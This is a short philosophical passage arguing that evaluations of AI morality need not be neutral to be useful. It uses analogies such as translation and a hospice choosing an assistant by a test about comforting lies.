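This objection doesn't weaken step 4 of the argument. "No evaluation of AI morality is neutral" describes evaluations but doesn't set a standard for them. Similarly, someone can say that no translation preserves everything in the original without thinking that translators have failed. The objection applies to the further claim that people should distrust or abandon evaluations *because* they aren't neutral.

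The sceptic might answer that the demand for neutrality comes from the developers. The sceptic doesn't have to endorse neutrality to show that a benchmark advertised as neutral fails the company's own standard. This reply works against anyone who presents crowd workers' labels as simply the correct judgements, but not against Vals AI, which says that it classifies answers about China from a liberal-democratic perspective, or against a developer that openly uses its own published principles as labels.

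The sceptic might instead say that the demand for neutrality is about evidence, not morality, because evidence offered to settle a dispute shouldn't presuppose that one side is right. Few people would reject this principle, but it only rules out using the hospital item to prove that comforting lies are wrong. A hospice that has already decided against such lies can still use the item to choose an assistant.

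Once neutrality is one value among others, a regulator has to weigh it against the rest. If she refuses to use any test that isn't neutral, she must either let AI assistants talk to patients without a moral test or keep them all out of hospitals, and both policies rest on a judgement about which risks patients should bear. She may still prefer her test to either policy, even if she regrets that some of the public reject its standard for judging lies.
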